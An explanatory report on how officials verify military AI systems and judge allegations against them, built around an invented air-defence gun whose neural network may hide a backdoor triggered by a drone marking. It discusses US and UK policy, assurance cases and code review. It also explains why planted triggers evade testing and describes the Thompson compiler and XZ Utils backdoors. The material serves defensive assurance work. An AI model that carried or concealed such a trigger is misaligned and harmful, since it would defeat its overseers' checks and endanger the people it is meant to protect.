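# Verifying military AI behaviour and deciding when to intervene

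## What officials have to judge, and who decides

Armed forces use artificial intelligence in weapons that find and fire at targets, in software that recommends targets to a headquarters, and in routine work such as maintenance planning. Before a force fields such a system, officials have to judge whether it will act as intended. They can draw on the supplier's documents, the program code, inspection of the trained model and tests, but each has gaps. Sometimes, after a system is fielded, someone claims that it does something nobody asked for, and officials have to judge that claim too. Most of the public record on how they do this comes from the United States and its Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

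### An invented example: the base-defence gun

In an invented case, a gun guards an air base against drones. Its sensors feed a neural network, bought from a supplier, which classifies each approaching object as a hostile drone or a friendly aircraft. An operator watches the gun and can stop it, but the gun can fire without an order. It passed all 600 tests in its trials. Six months later, an engineer at the supplier alleges that the latest version of the network keeps the gun from firing on drones with a certain marking.

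If the engineer is right, anyone who knows the marking can fly a bomb into the base. But if the commander switches the gun off and the engineer is wrong, any drone can get in.

### Intended behaviour, verification and validation

Intended behaviour is what a system should and should not do under stated conditions, as set by its requirements, the law and the commander's orders together. The gun, for example, might be required to stop small drones before they reach the fence. The law forbids it to fire on a medical helicopter. Tonight's orders may rule out firing north of the runway until a friendly patrol has landed. These instructions come from different people and change at different rates. A contract can fix a requirement for years, while an order may last an hour. The stated conditions are the system's operating conditions, meaning the range of places, weather, targets, opponents and tasks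 for which officials have approved it. Nobody has promised that it will behave as intended outside that range.

A project's written requirements may be incomplete from the start, and anything they leave out will also be missing from every test that engineers derive from them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten Department of Defense AI projects for a report of October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

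This is why there are two kinds of checking. Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions they will meet. Suppose the gun's specification lists twelve types of drone and requires the gun to engage all of them in daylight. If the gun does so every time, it passes verification. Then the base's own reconnaissance platoon buys a commercial quadcopter of a type on the list, and the gun shoots it down, as its specification requires. The gun fails validation, and further testing against the specification would not have exposed the problem, because the problem was in the specification itself.

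### Why a neural network is different from written code

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If a program holds fire on objects slower than 20 metres per second, that number appears in the code, where a reviewer can find it. A neural network also has code, but the code mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. The network's weights, which are learned numbers and often run into the billions, determine whether it classifies a shape as a drone or an aircraft. Engineers supply labelled examples, and a training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's output with the label and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process can produce a rule such as "treat this marking as friendly" without anyone having written it, and the rule will usually be spread across many weights. A supplier can also change how the gun behaves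 by sending a new file of weights, without changing the code.

### Four ways to depart from intention

An ordinary error is a wrong output within the operating conditions. For example, the network might mistake a hostile drone in clear daylight for a friendly aircraft because it learned an imperfect rule in training. Such errors happen at some rate, so the evidence for them is statistical. Any competent tester can reproduce them without inside knowledge by running enough trials of the right sort.

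To detect use outside the approved operating conditions, an investigator has to compare the approval with the log of where, when and against what the gun operated. If officials approved the gun for a temperate coast and the army ships it to a desert, a retest under the original conditions will show no fault, because the network has not changed.

Misuse depends on what people did. If a crew knows about a friendly flight but leaves the gun in automatic mode, and it fires on the aircraft, the crew has misused a machine that worked. Evidence of misuse comes from switch settings, orders, training files and the crew's own accounts, not from inspecting the network.

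A hidden function is behaviour that someone planted in code or weights without the buyer's knowledge. It is a backdoor if a particular input triggers it, as the marking would here. Tests, which officials usually rely on, are the least likely place to find evidence of a backdoor, because whoever plants one will pick a trigger that testers are unlikely to present. A clean test record is therefore roughly as likely with a backdoor as without one. Any traces would be in the weights, the training data, the record of who changed the model and when, and the memories of the people who worked on it.

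These categories can be hard to tell apart. The engineer could be right about the marking even if there was no saboteur. Friendly drones in the training pictures may have happened to carry a similar marking, and the model could have learned to treat it as a sign of a friend, which would be ordinary error. Or the supplier may have deliberately trained the model to spare an ally's drones and failed to tell the buyer. In each case, the gun's log would show the same thing, an object detected and no shot fired. Officials therefore can't identify the cause from the behaviour alone, but they need to know it to choose a remedy, because retraining can correct an innocent mistake but is a poor response to sabotage by someone on the supplier's staff.

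### The approval path in DoD Directive 3000.09

The American rule for weapons of this kind is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank candidates itself. The directive covers both kinds from design to use. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided or manually guided munitions, or systems that are not weapons.

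DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, is more permissive than its reputation suggests. Michael Horowitz, the DoD official then responsible for it, told reporters in 2023 that it prohibits no particular weapon and does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. The 2012 version did not require a "human in the loop" either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase did not appear in DoD policy at all. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

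The directive requires verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. These must include repeated cyber testing and an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which appears only when the parts work together. The aim is a system that functions as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". For AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system on new data. After the first round of operational testing, any change to the system must be checked to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. The measures must give "sufficient confidence", in proportion to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, but the directive sets no pass mark and leaves the people who sign to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

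The weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research under secretary. Before fielding, the approvers must verify, among other things, that a legal review is complete, that training and controls let operators use the weapon with judgement, and that monitoring is in place to catch changes in environment, data or use. The GAO survey gives some reason to doubt that monitoring always follows. Three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, KJZZ reports, though not every project was a weapon.

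In cases of urgent military need, any of these under secretaries or the Vice Chairman may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver. The waiver applies only to the senior review and does not cover the testing duties, which are in a different section of the directive.

In January 2026, DoD's *AI Acceleration Strategy* set up a Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive non-statutory requirements in testing, contracting and hiring, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The tests that the Deputy Secretary's waiver leaves in place are required by a directive, not a statute, so the Board could apparently waive them.

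Outsiders can assess the text of the senior review rule, but it is hard for them to tell how the review works in practice. In March 2019 a DoD spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review. In August 2023 an official said that the process had begun and that the details were classified (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

### The 2026 review and the Coons–Reed bill

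On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. Part of the debate since then has been about definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the weapon now includes the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects what to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the force, and that the definition should cover this software. A targeting program that isn't part of a particular weapon can currently fall outside the directive altogether. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest update.

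Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision could shorten testing. He warned that adversaries might then manipulate half-tested systems into killing friendly troops or civilians, so that the United States would lose its bases abroad. Kane and Chaudhry note that NSPM-11 makes assurance one of its four pillars but assigns it no office or funding.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No updated directive was publicly known by early December 2026, so as far as outsiders can tell, the January 2023 text is still in force.

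Three days after NSPM-11, Senators Coons and Reed (2026) proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which copies long passages of the directive but changes who decides. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would be the sole reviewer of each system before prototyping, and would review it again in consultation with the Vice Chairman before fielding. A verification would lapse after three years, whereas approvals under the directive do not expire. A "substantially similar variant" of a verified system would also count as verified. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, DoD's independent tester, would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions. During a conflict, the under secretary could waive the updated legal review "for longer than one year", which may be a slip for "no longer than".

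The Senate Armed Services Committee put largely the same language into its draft of the annual defence authorisation act, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft adds a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It also reports that DoD's budget request would cut the independent tester's funding by two-thirds in the same year that the bill would expand the tester's duties.

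None of this was law at the end of November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future on 17 November as uncertain, with Democrats about to take both chambers. Congress was still negotiating the final version on 28 November, according to a newspaper column, Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*

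The people who shape testing may change. Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command in operation by 1 October 2027. A 30 November memo states that he can delegate existing authorities if Congress passes no legislation, as reported in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The office preparing the command is already developing a new acquisition process built around rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

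### A British contrast

In the United Kingdom, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, applies to AI across defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024. It covers software that suggests targets to a headquarters, so officials don't have to decide first whether that software counts as a weapon system. It also places responsibility at a lower level than the American directive, which refers a narrow class of weapons to three of the most senior people in the department. Under JSP 936, defence organisations appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to answer for how they apply the rules.

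### Which rules reach the gun

Those three people would probably never review the base-defence gun. The directive exempts it from senior review because an operator supervises it, it fires at equipment rather than people, and it protects a staffed installation from attacks too fast or too numerous for manual defence. The service that owns the gun approves it through ordinary channels and documents why the exemption applies. The gun must still undergo testing and legal review.

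The exemption matters once the supplier starts sending updates. A weapon that went through senior review needs a new one if its algorithms change so much that they fall outside the original approval. The exempt gun needs only the further checks for degraded safety features that the directive requires after any change. The directive defines failure broadly, as any loss of intended function, and lists infiltration of the supply chain as a cause. But it describes minimising failure as reducing *unintended engagements*, meaning force against the wrong people or objects, "while meeting mission objectives". Letting a hostile drone through is not an unintended engagement. Testers who checked the latest model only for wrongful firing could therefore satisfy most of the text and miss the fault the engineer alleges.

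Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026, however, puts pressure on officials to limit safety and legal reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, that legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the information has arrived, and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). If officials don't treat a new set of weights as a material change, the services may not repeat the safety review. Officials have good reason to treat it as one, because the gun's behaviour depends on the weights.

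Passing the Coons–Reed bill as introduced would not protect the gun's tests from the Barrier Removal Board. Unlike the directive's exemption, the bill's exceptions remove supervised weapons that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks from the policy to which the bill ties its testing duties. The directive alone would therefore still require the gun's tests.

Neither the directive nor the bill sets out a procedure for handling an engineer's allegation. But the directive makes the service that owns the gun responsible for noticing when a change in design or surroundings means the gun needs more testing, so the officials who approved it would receive the allegation first.

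## What documentation can show

When the engineer's allegation arrives, officials can start reading the documentation before they test anything or switch the gun off. It may settle some simple questions within hours, such as whether the supplier has changed the network since the trials. But the supplier or the project office wrote most of the documents, and both have an interest in keeping the gun in service.

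### Six documents to ask for

| Document | What an official can infer | What an official cannot infer |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What the buyer asked for and the supplier agreed to deliver | Whether the list is complete, or whether the gun meets it |
| Record of training data | Which aircraft, weather and places the network had examples of, and where the examples came from | What the network learned from them |
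| Description of the model and its known limits | Which weaknesses the supplier disclosed | That the model has no other weaknesses |
| Test plan and results | How the tested version did on the planned tests, and whether testers dropped any of them | How the gun does in conditions outside the plan |
| Change log | Which version the gun was running on a given day, and who approved it | How a change affected behaviour, or whether someone made a change without logging it |
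| Custody record (who held the files) | Who had the chance to alter the files | Whether the files were sound when the record began |

Suppose the training-data record lists 4,000 pictures of friendly drones, and most of the drones carry the marking the engineer described. That would support the explanation that the network learned the rule by accident. If none of the pictures has the marking, the engineer may be wrong, or someone may have trained the network on pictures that aren't in the record. The record alone can't settle whether the network was sabotaged, because a saboteur is unlikely to have documented it.

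A custody record is much more useful if each person who held a file also noted its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file. Changing even one weight produces a different string. If the hash of the weights now in the gun matches the one noted at the trials, the gun is almost certainly running the network that was tested. If the hashes differ, the testers tested a different network. A match does not clear the supplier's staff, because anyone who planted the behaviour during training did so before there was a finished file to hash.

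The custody record may also have to start before the supplier's own work. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, warn that developers build on models pre-trained by others, whose weights can carry a backdoor into a fielded system. As a remedy, they describe an AI bill of materials, a parts list that includes where the datasets came from and how the developer configured the training.

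### Whether anyone kept the records

An official who asks for all six documents may find that nobody had clear instructions to keep some of them. Lugo and Davis examined DoD's Software Acquisition Pathway, its main route for buying software. They invented two programmes, one for AI and one for conventional software, and followed both through the planning phase, noting at each decision whether policy gave explicit support, partial support or none. Programmes on the pathway must write strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and product support. The guidance on general cybersecurity was consistently good, but guidance was weak or missing on how to manage training data, trace a model's history, decide when to retrain it and handle a decline in its performance.

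Lugo and Davis list 20 policies and guides that programme staff may have to consult. Part of the trouble is that the five specifically about AI are all supplements to the core instructions, and each programme office must work out for itself what they require. Lugo and Davis studied policy texts, not real programmes, so a careful office may well keep better records than the policy demands.

Suppliers may also keep records that they won't share. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force complained to GAO about its industry partners' proprietary models, which lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics. Civilian agencies have gaps in their records too. OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* reports that Department of Homeland Security officials had not documented where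 the data behind a tool for detecting personal information came from.

A buyer has the most leverage over a supplier before signing the contract, so that is the time to secure access to records. Programme offices could learn from each other which terms work. However, GAO found in a review of AI purchases that the agencies it examined, including DoD, were not yet systematically collecting such lessons.

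### How an assurance case works

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It is meant to give reasons for trusting the gun, which even a complete set of records doesn't do. The writer starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, argues for it, and attaches evidence to each step, so that a sceptical reader can object to a particular step.

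Here is a short case for the gun, with invented figures:

- Claim: within its approved operating conditions, the gun will not engage friendly aircraft.
- Argument: the gun engages a friendly aircraft only if the network classifies it as hostile and the operator then fails to stop the gun. Each of these is rare, so the two together are very rare.
- Evidence about the network: in 200 of the 600 trials, testers flew friendly aircraft past the gun, and it never fired.
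- Evidence about the operator: in 40 drills, trainers called out that the target was friendly, and the operator stopped the gun in time in 38.

The weakest step is the one from the 200 trials to the conclusion that the network rarely makes this mistake at the base. It depends on the unstated assumption that the network and the aircraft at the base are like those in the trials. Officials can check the network by comparing hashes. If the supplier has sent new weights since the trials, the trials tested a network that is no longer in the gun, and the case fails until someone repeats them. Officials can check the aircraft by comparing those in the trials with those that fly near the base. If an allied squadron arrived last month with a type that nobody tested, the 200 trials provide little evidence of how the network will handle it.

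A less obvious problem with the evidence about the operator is that drills may overstate how often operators catch the network's mistakes. Suppose the network misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 200. Operators failed in 2 of 40 drills, or one in 20, so the writer multiplies the two rates and gets one wrongful engagement for every 4,000 friendly aircraft. But in the drills, a trainer had told the operator that the target was friendly. In real use, the operator sees the aircraft labelled on screen as a hostile drone and may well believe it. If operators catch only half of the network's mistakes in those conditions, the rate is one in 400, ten times higher than the writer's estimate.

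Fixing both problems would still not address the engineer's allegation that the gun lets hostile drones through. The first assurance case covers only the claim that the gun will never engage a friendly aircraft, which would be true even of a gun with no ammunition. Officials need a second assurance case for the claim that the gun will engage the drones on its list.

### The Nimrod safety case

People writing an assurance case can also go wrong by assuming its claim is true before they start. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry into the wider causes, and the government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

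Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and that a hot duct had ignited it, according to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Manufacturers had introduced the design flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. In 2002 new regulations made a safety case, an assurance case about safety, compulsory for military aircraft, which should have brought the flaws to light. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

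The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated writing the safety case as filling in forms. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the hazard of a fire at the duct was both. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the BAE reports. The project team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

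The existing documents were enough to show that something was wrong, without special access or a new test. BAE's reports listed the fire hazard as unresolved, and an official who had asked for the evidence behind the "Tolerable" rating would have found very little. Haddon-Cave did not reject safety cases, and he judged that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He recommended that the ministry bring the work in-house, make it more focused and rename the documents "Risk Cases". In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he also criticised obscure language, too little input from operators and audits that covered only process.

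The gun's 600 passed tests could have the same effect as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying. An official who already believes the gun is sound will tend to treat a missing record as a formality. But the cases differ, because engineers could have traced the Nimrod's fuel and hot duct on drawings, whereas nobody can find a trigger in a neural network by working down a list of hazards.

### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

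GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837), published on 14 October 2026, contains the survey in which officials described gaps in requirements and monitoring. A Senate report had called for a review of how DoD carries out its policy on "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A May 2021 memorandum set out the approach's six tenets.

The ten projects came from ten different parts of the department. Five of these were armed services, and the others were agencies and commands such as the Defense Intelligence Agency and Cyber Command. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which gives these results:

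| Question | Answers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Do the project's requirements match the tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Does guidance establish an oversight body? | Nine had established one or begun to |

News outlets describe the four projects with unaligned requirements differently. EconoTimes reports that none of the requirements matched the tenets, while KJZZ reports only that the requirements were not aligned with them, which could mean that some were and some weren't. The projects did not necessarily break a rule in either case. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in the story KJZZ carried that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction.

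GAO also looked at the central staff meant to help projects apply the tenets. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete by April 2026. DoD accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing problem, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

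A survey of ten can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems, so DoD can't say that everyone in charge of an AI project knows the plan for monitoring it. DoD had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. GAO did not design its sample to represent the department and warns against generalising from it. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74% of all projects, at 95% confidence. The staffing figure doesn't have this limitation, because GAO counted all ten posts.

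The answers are also about paperwork and what officials knew. Nobody tested the systems for the survey, so it gives no reason to think the systems in the four projects with unaligned requirements behave worse than those in the other six. An official who does not know of any monitoring may work on a project that somebody else has arranged to monitor. The timing also matters, because most of the survey took place while the council was not meeting, and all of it came before the January 2026 strategy that required the department to speed up.

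### Promises and behaviour

The best argument for documents is that they establish what the supplier promised and who answers for it. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon said the department often struggles with "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", Military Times reports. Suppose the gun's requirements list 12 types of drone, with no exception for markings, and the gun spares one because of a marking. The supplier has then failed to deliver what it agreed to, and the buyer can demand a correction before anyone knows whether the cause was sabotage or a poor choice of training pictures. Signing a test report also gives the signer a reason to check the work, though it did not have that effect on QinetiQ.

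Critics of documentation reply that it describes how people made a system, not how the system behaves. A supplier can follow a good process and still deliver a faulty network, and a careless supplier can deliver a sound one by luck. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, as writing that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". A complete file justifies confidence only if the process behind it tends to catch the kind of fault in question. For example, a review of training data can reveal a lack of pictures taken in snow, but it is unlikely to reveal a trigger planted by the person who compiled the data record.

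The critics are right about the engineer's allegation, at least when the records are in order. An honest supplier and a competent saboteur would both produce a complete file, so a complete file hardly helps officials tell them apart. Discrepancies are more informative, some much more than others. A missing record of training data is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because DoD's guidance on keeping one is so thin that honest suppliers will often lack it too. Weights in the gun that don't match any version in the change log are much harder to explain innocently, and officials should find out who installed them before relying on any of the gun's test results.

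## What code review can show

Officials can use matching hashes to confirm which files are in the gun, but someone still has to open the files and work out what they do. Most of them contain ordinary software, and one contains the weights of the trained network. Reviewers can answer many questions about the ordinary software by reading it, but almost none about the network by reading its weights.

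| Part of the gun's software | A question that reading the code can settle |
|---|---|
| Sensor handling | Does the program discard radar returns below a certain speed? |
| Fire control | Can a firing command bypass the operator's stop switch? |
| Limits | Can the gun fire into an arc that the crew has closed? |
| Logging | Does the program record every object it detects, or only those it fires at? |
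| Updates | Will the gun load a file that lacks the supplier's digital signature? |
| Trained network | How large is the network, and what form do its inputs and outputs take? |

*Defense Software for a Contested Future* (National Academies, 2025) concludes that a human auditor cannot judge from a network's code whether it is safe or reliable.

Reviewers should read the ordinary code first, even though the engineer's allegation is about the network. A programmer could produce the same fault with one line that drops a track whenever the camera software reports a certain marking. If reviewers find that line, they have confirmed the fault without examining the network's weights.

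### Human reading and automated analysis

Suppose a friendly patrol is landing north of the runway, and tonight's orders forbid firing into the arc from 350 degrees, through due north, to 10 degrees. The crew types in the two bearings, and the gun should hold fire whenever its barrel points between them. The programmer wrote the code to hold fire if the gun's bearing is greater than the first number and less than the second. That works for an arc from 40 to 80 degrees, but no bearing is both greater than 350 and less than 10, so the code would let the gun fire into tonight's arc.

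A human reviewer starts from the requirement, finds the code that is supposed to meet it, and follows the data from the sensor to the trigger. A good reviewer will ask what happens at due north and find this fault in minutes. Human reviewers can also notice when a program meets its specification but the specification is wrong. But they get tired, and they easily approve a condition that sounds right in English. They are also bad at finding faults that appear only when distant parts of a large program interact.

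A static analyser examines source code without running it, by following the values each part of the program could hold. It checks every line for known kinds of mistake, such as reading past the end of a list or using a number before the program has set it. It would probably miss the fault at due north, because comparing a bearing with two numbers is legal code and the tool has no information about what a closed arc is. It also raises warnings about sound code, which people have to sort through. A saboteur can run the same analyser and rewrite the planted code until the warnings stop.

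### Proving that the gun cannot fire into a closed arc

For a formal proof, engineers write down a property in mathematical form, and a tool checks whether it follows from the code for every possible input. Here the property is that whenever the program sends the firing command, the barrel is outside the closed arc. With the faulty code the proof fails, and many tools will produce a counterexample, such as an arc from 350 to 10 with the barrel at 355. Once the programmer has fixed the comparison, the firing rule is:

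fire = (network output is "hostile") AND (operator has not stopped the gun) AND (barrel is outside the arc)

The gun fires only if all the conditions joined by AND are true. When the barrel is inside the arc, the last condition is false, so the gun does not fire, whatever the network's output. The tool treats that output as an unknown that could take any value, so the result covers a good network, a badly trained one and one that a saboteur has altered. No one has to redo the proof when the supplier sends new weights, as long as the ordinary code stays the same.

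The proof depends on assumptions about everything outside the firing rule. If the mount misreads its bearing by two degrees, a round can pass about 50 metres inside the arc at a range of 1,500 metres. If the crew types in the wrong arc, the gun will keep to that arc. The proof also assumes that nothing can bypass the rule to fire the gun, and that the software running the network cannot overwrite the memory where the arc is stored. An operating system with its own proofs can provide that separation. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the 8,700 lines of C in a small operating-system kernel met their specification, but they had to assume that the hardware, some low-level code and the compiler were correct.

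A closed arc doesn't address the engineer's allegation that the gun fails to fire, but ordinary code can help there too. A programmer could add a rule that sounds an alarm whenever radar tracks an object within 800 metres that has not sent a friendly identification code, whatever the network's output. Engineers could prove that no network output can silence the alarm. The crew would then have a chance to stop a marked drone by hand, though birds would cause false alarms.

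Proofs about the network itself are possible but much more limited. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 artificial neurons each, and the National Academies warn that such methods have difficulty with large networks. A proof also needs a precise statement of what the network should do. The inputs to a collision-avoidance network are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write down what it should do when another aircraft is close and directly ahead. The gun's network takes in pictures, and nobody has a formula for which pictures show a hostile drone.

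### Thompson's compiler and reproducible builds

Reviewers read source code, but the gun runs a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler makes from the source. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson explained how a binary can contain something that isn't in anyone's source code.

Thompson's trick starts with a change that makes the compiler add a secret password that always works whenever it compiles the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would spot this, so Thompson added a second change that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. He could then compile this version once, install the binary and delete both changes from the source. From then on, every login program still accepts the secret password, even though the source code for both the login program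 and the compiler is clean. Thompson said he had first read of the idea in an Air Force critique of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system.

Reproducible builds solve part of this problem. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. The buyer's engineers can then compile the gun's source on their own computers and compare the hash of the result with that of the program in the gun. If the hashes match, nobody added anything on the supplier's build machine. This takes some preparation, because compilers often write the date or a folder name into their output, which makes builds differ even when nobody has tampered with them. The buyer also needs the supplier's source and tools, and again has to ask for them before signing the contract.

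Two builds made with the same corrupted compiler would still match. David A. Wheeler proposed a test for this problem called diverse double-compiling. A reviewer compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. The output should be identical to the suspect compiler's binary. If it is, a saboteur could have escaped notice only by corrupting both compilers in compatible ways.

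Officials can check that the gun has the weights that were delivered, but they generally can't rebuild those weights from the training data to see whether somebody added something. Training involves random choices, and small differences in the order of arithmetic can change the result, so two training runs on the same data tend to produce different weights even without tampering.

### How an engineer found the XZ Utils backdoor

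If source code is malicious, a reproducible build will reliably produce a malicious binary. XZ Utils is a free data-compression package that many Linux systems use. From 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements to the project, while other accounts complained that its sole maintainer was too slow. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor. Some Linux systems load XZ's code into the program that handles remote logins, and the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those systems.

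Thousands of people could have read the source code, but little of the attack was visible there. Jia Tan had hidden the harmful code in compressed files that looked like test data, which people rarely read. The script that unpacked the code during a build was in the release archive but not in the public repository, where programmers usually look. Comparing the two would have revealed the script, but it might not have seemed suspicious because release archives often contain extra files for innocent reasons.

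Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while measuring the speed of a database. He noticed that remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered odd memory errors in earlier tests. He traced both problems to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024, when the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but not their stable releases.

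Freund found the XZ backdoor by following a symptom, not by reviewing the code. He had the skill to trace it and access to everything he needed to inspect. A buyer could let its own engineers measure the gun's software just as freely, but they would be unlikely to catch a trigger in the weights this way. A typical image classifier performs the same multiplications on every picture, so a marked drone would take no longer to process than an unmarked one.

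### The Chinook Mk 2 engine software

Unlike Thompson's trick and the XZ backdoor, most of the problems reviewers find are accidental, and it can be hard to say what they prove. In 1993 a contractor reviewed the engine software of a British military helicopter and found hundreds of problems, which people argued about for the next 18 years.

Boeing was upgrading the Royal Air Force's Chinooks to the Mk 2, in which a computer controlled fuel flow to the engines. This Full Authority Digital Electronic Control, or FADEC, relied on software for both its main channel and its backup. A pre-production version of the system had already let an engine overspeed on the ground in 1989, damaging a Chinook. The Ministry of Defence took legal action against Boeing and the engine maker, Textron Lycoming, and the software was redesigned, according to Hansard (1999).

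Boscombe Down, the ministry's aircraft test centre, was still concerned about how Textron Lycoming had checked the software, so EDS-Scicon, an outside contractor, reviewed it in July 1993. EDS-Scicon used static code analysis, a mathematical examination of the code and its documents. A defence minister told Parliament that EDS-Scicon stopped after reviewing 17% of the code, having made 485 observations (Hansard, 1997).

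Fewer than 485 of these were serious. A Boscombe Down superintendent set out the figures in a memo of 30 September 1993, which appears in Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010):

| | Category one | Category two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 21 | 153 | 174 |
| Documentation | 35 | 39 | 74 |
| Total | 56 | 192 | 248 |

Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2's safety-critical backup system was faulty* gives EDS-Scicon's own total for the two categories as 249 and the program's length as 16,254 lines. If the 17% refers to lines, the reviewers found a serious anomaly about every 16 lines. The superintendent thought one in category one and three to five in category two would have been more reasonable. Scaling the reviewers' findings up to the whole program would give roughly 120 in category one and 900 in category two. The superintendent would have rejected that estimate because, according to the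 memo, software errors are not random and sampling can't predict them.

An anomaly may never cause a fault. The anomaly that the superintendent called "positively dangerous" was the software's reliance on an undocumented feature of its processor. Hawker Siddeley, which wrote the software, replied that the code behaved correctly. That could have been true even if EDS-Scicon was right to worry that the chip's manufacturer might one day change the feature.

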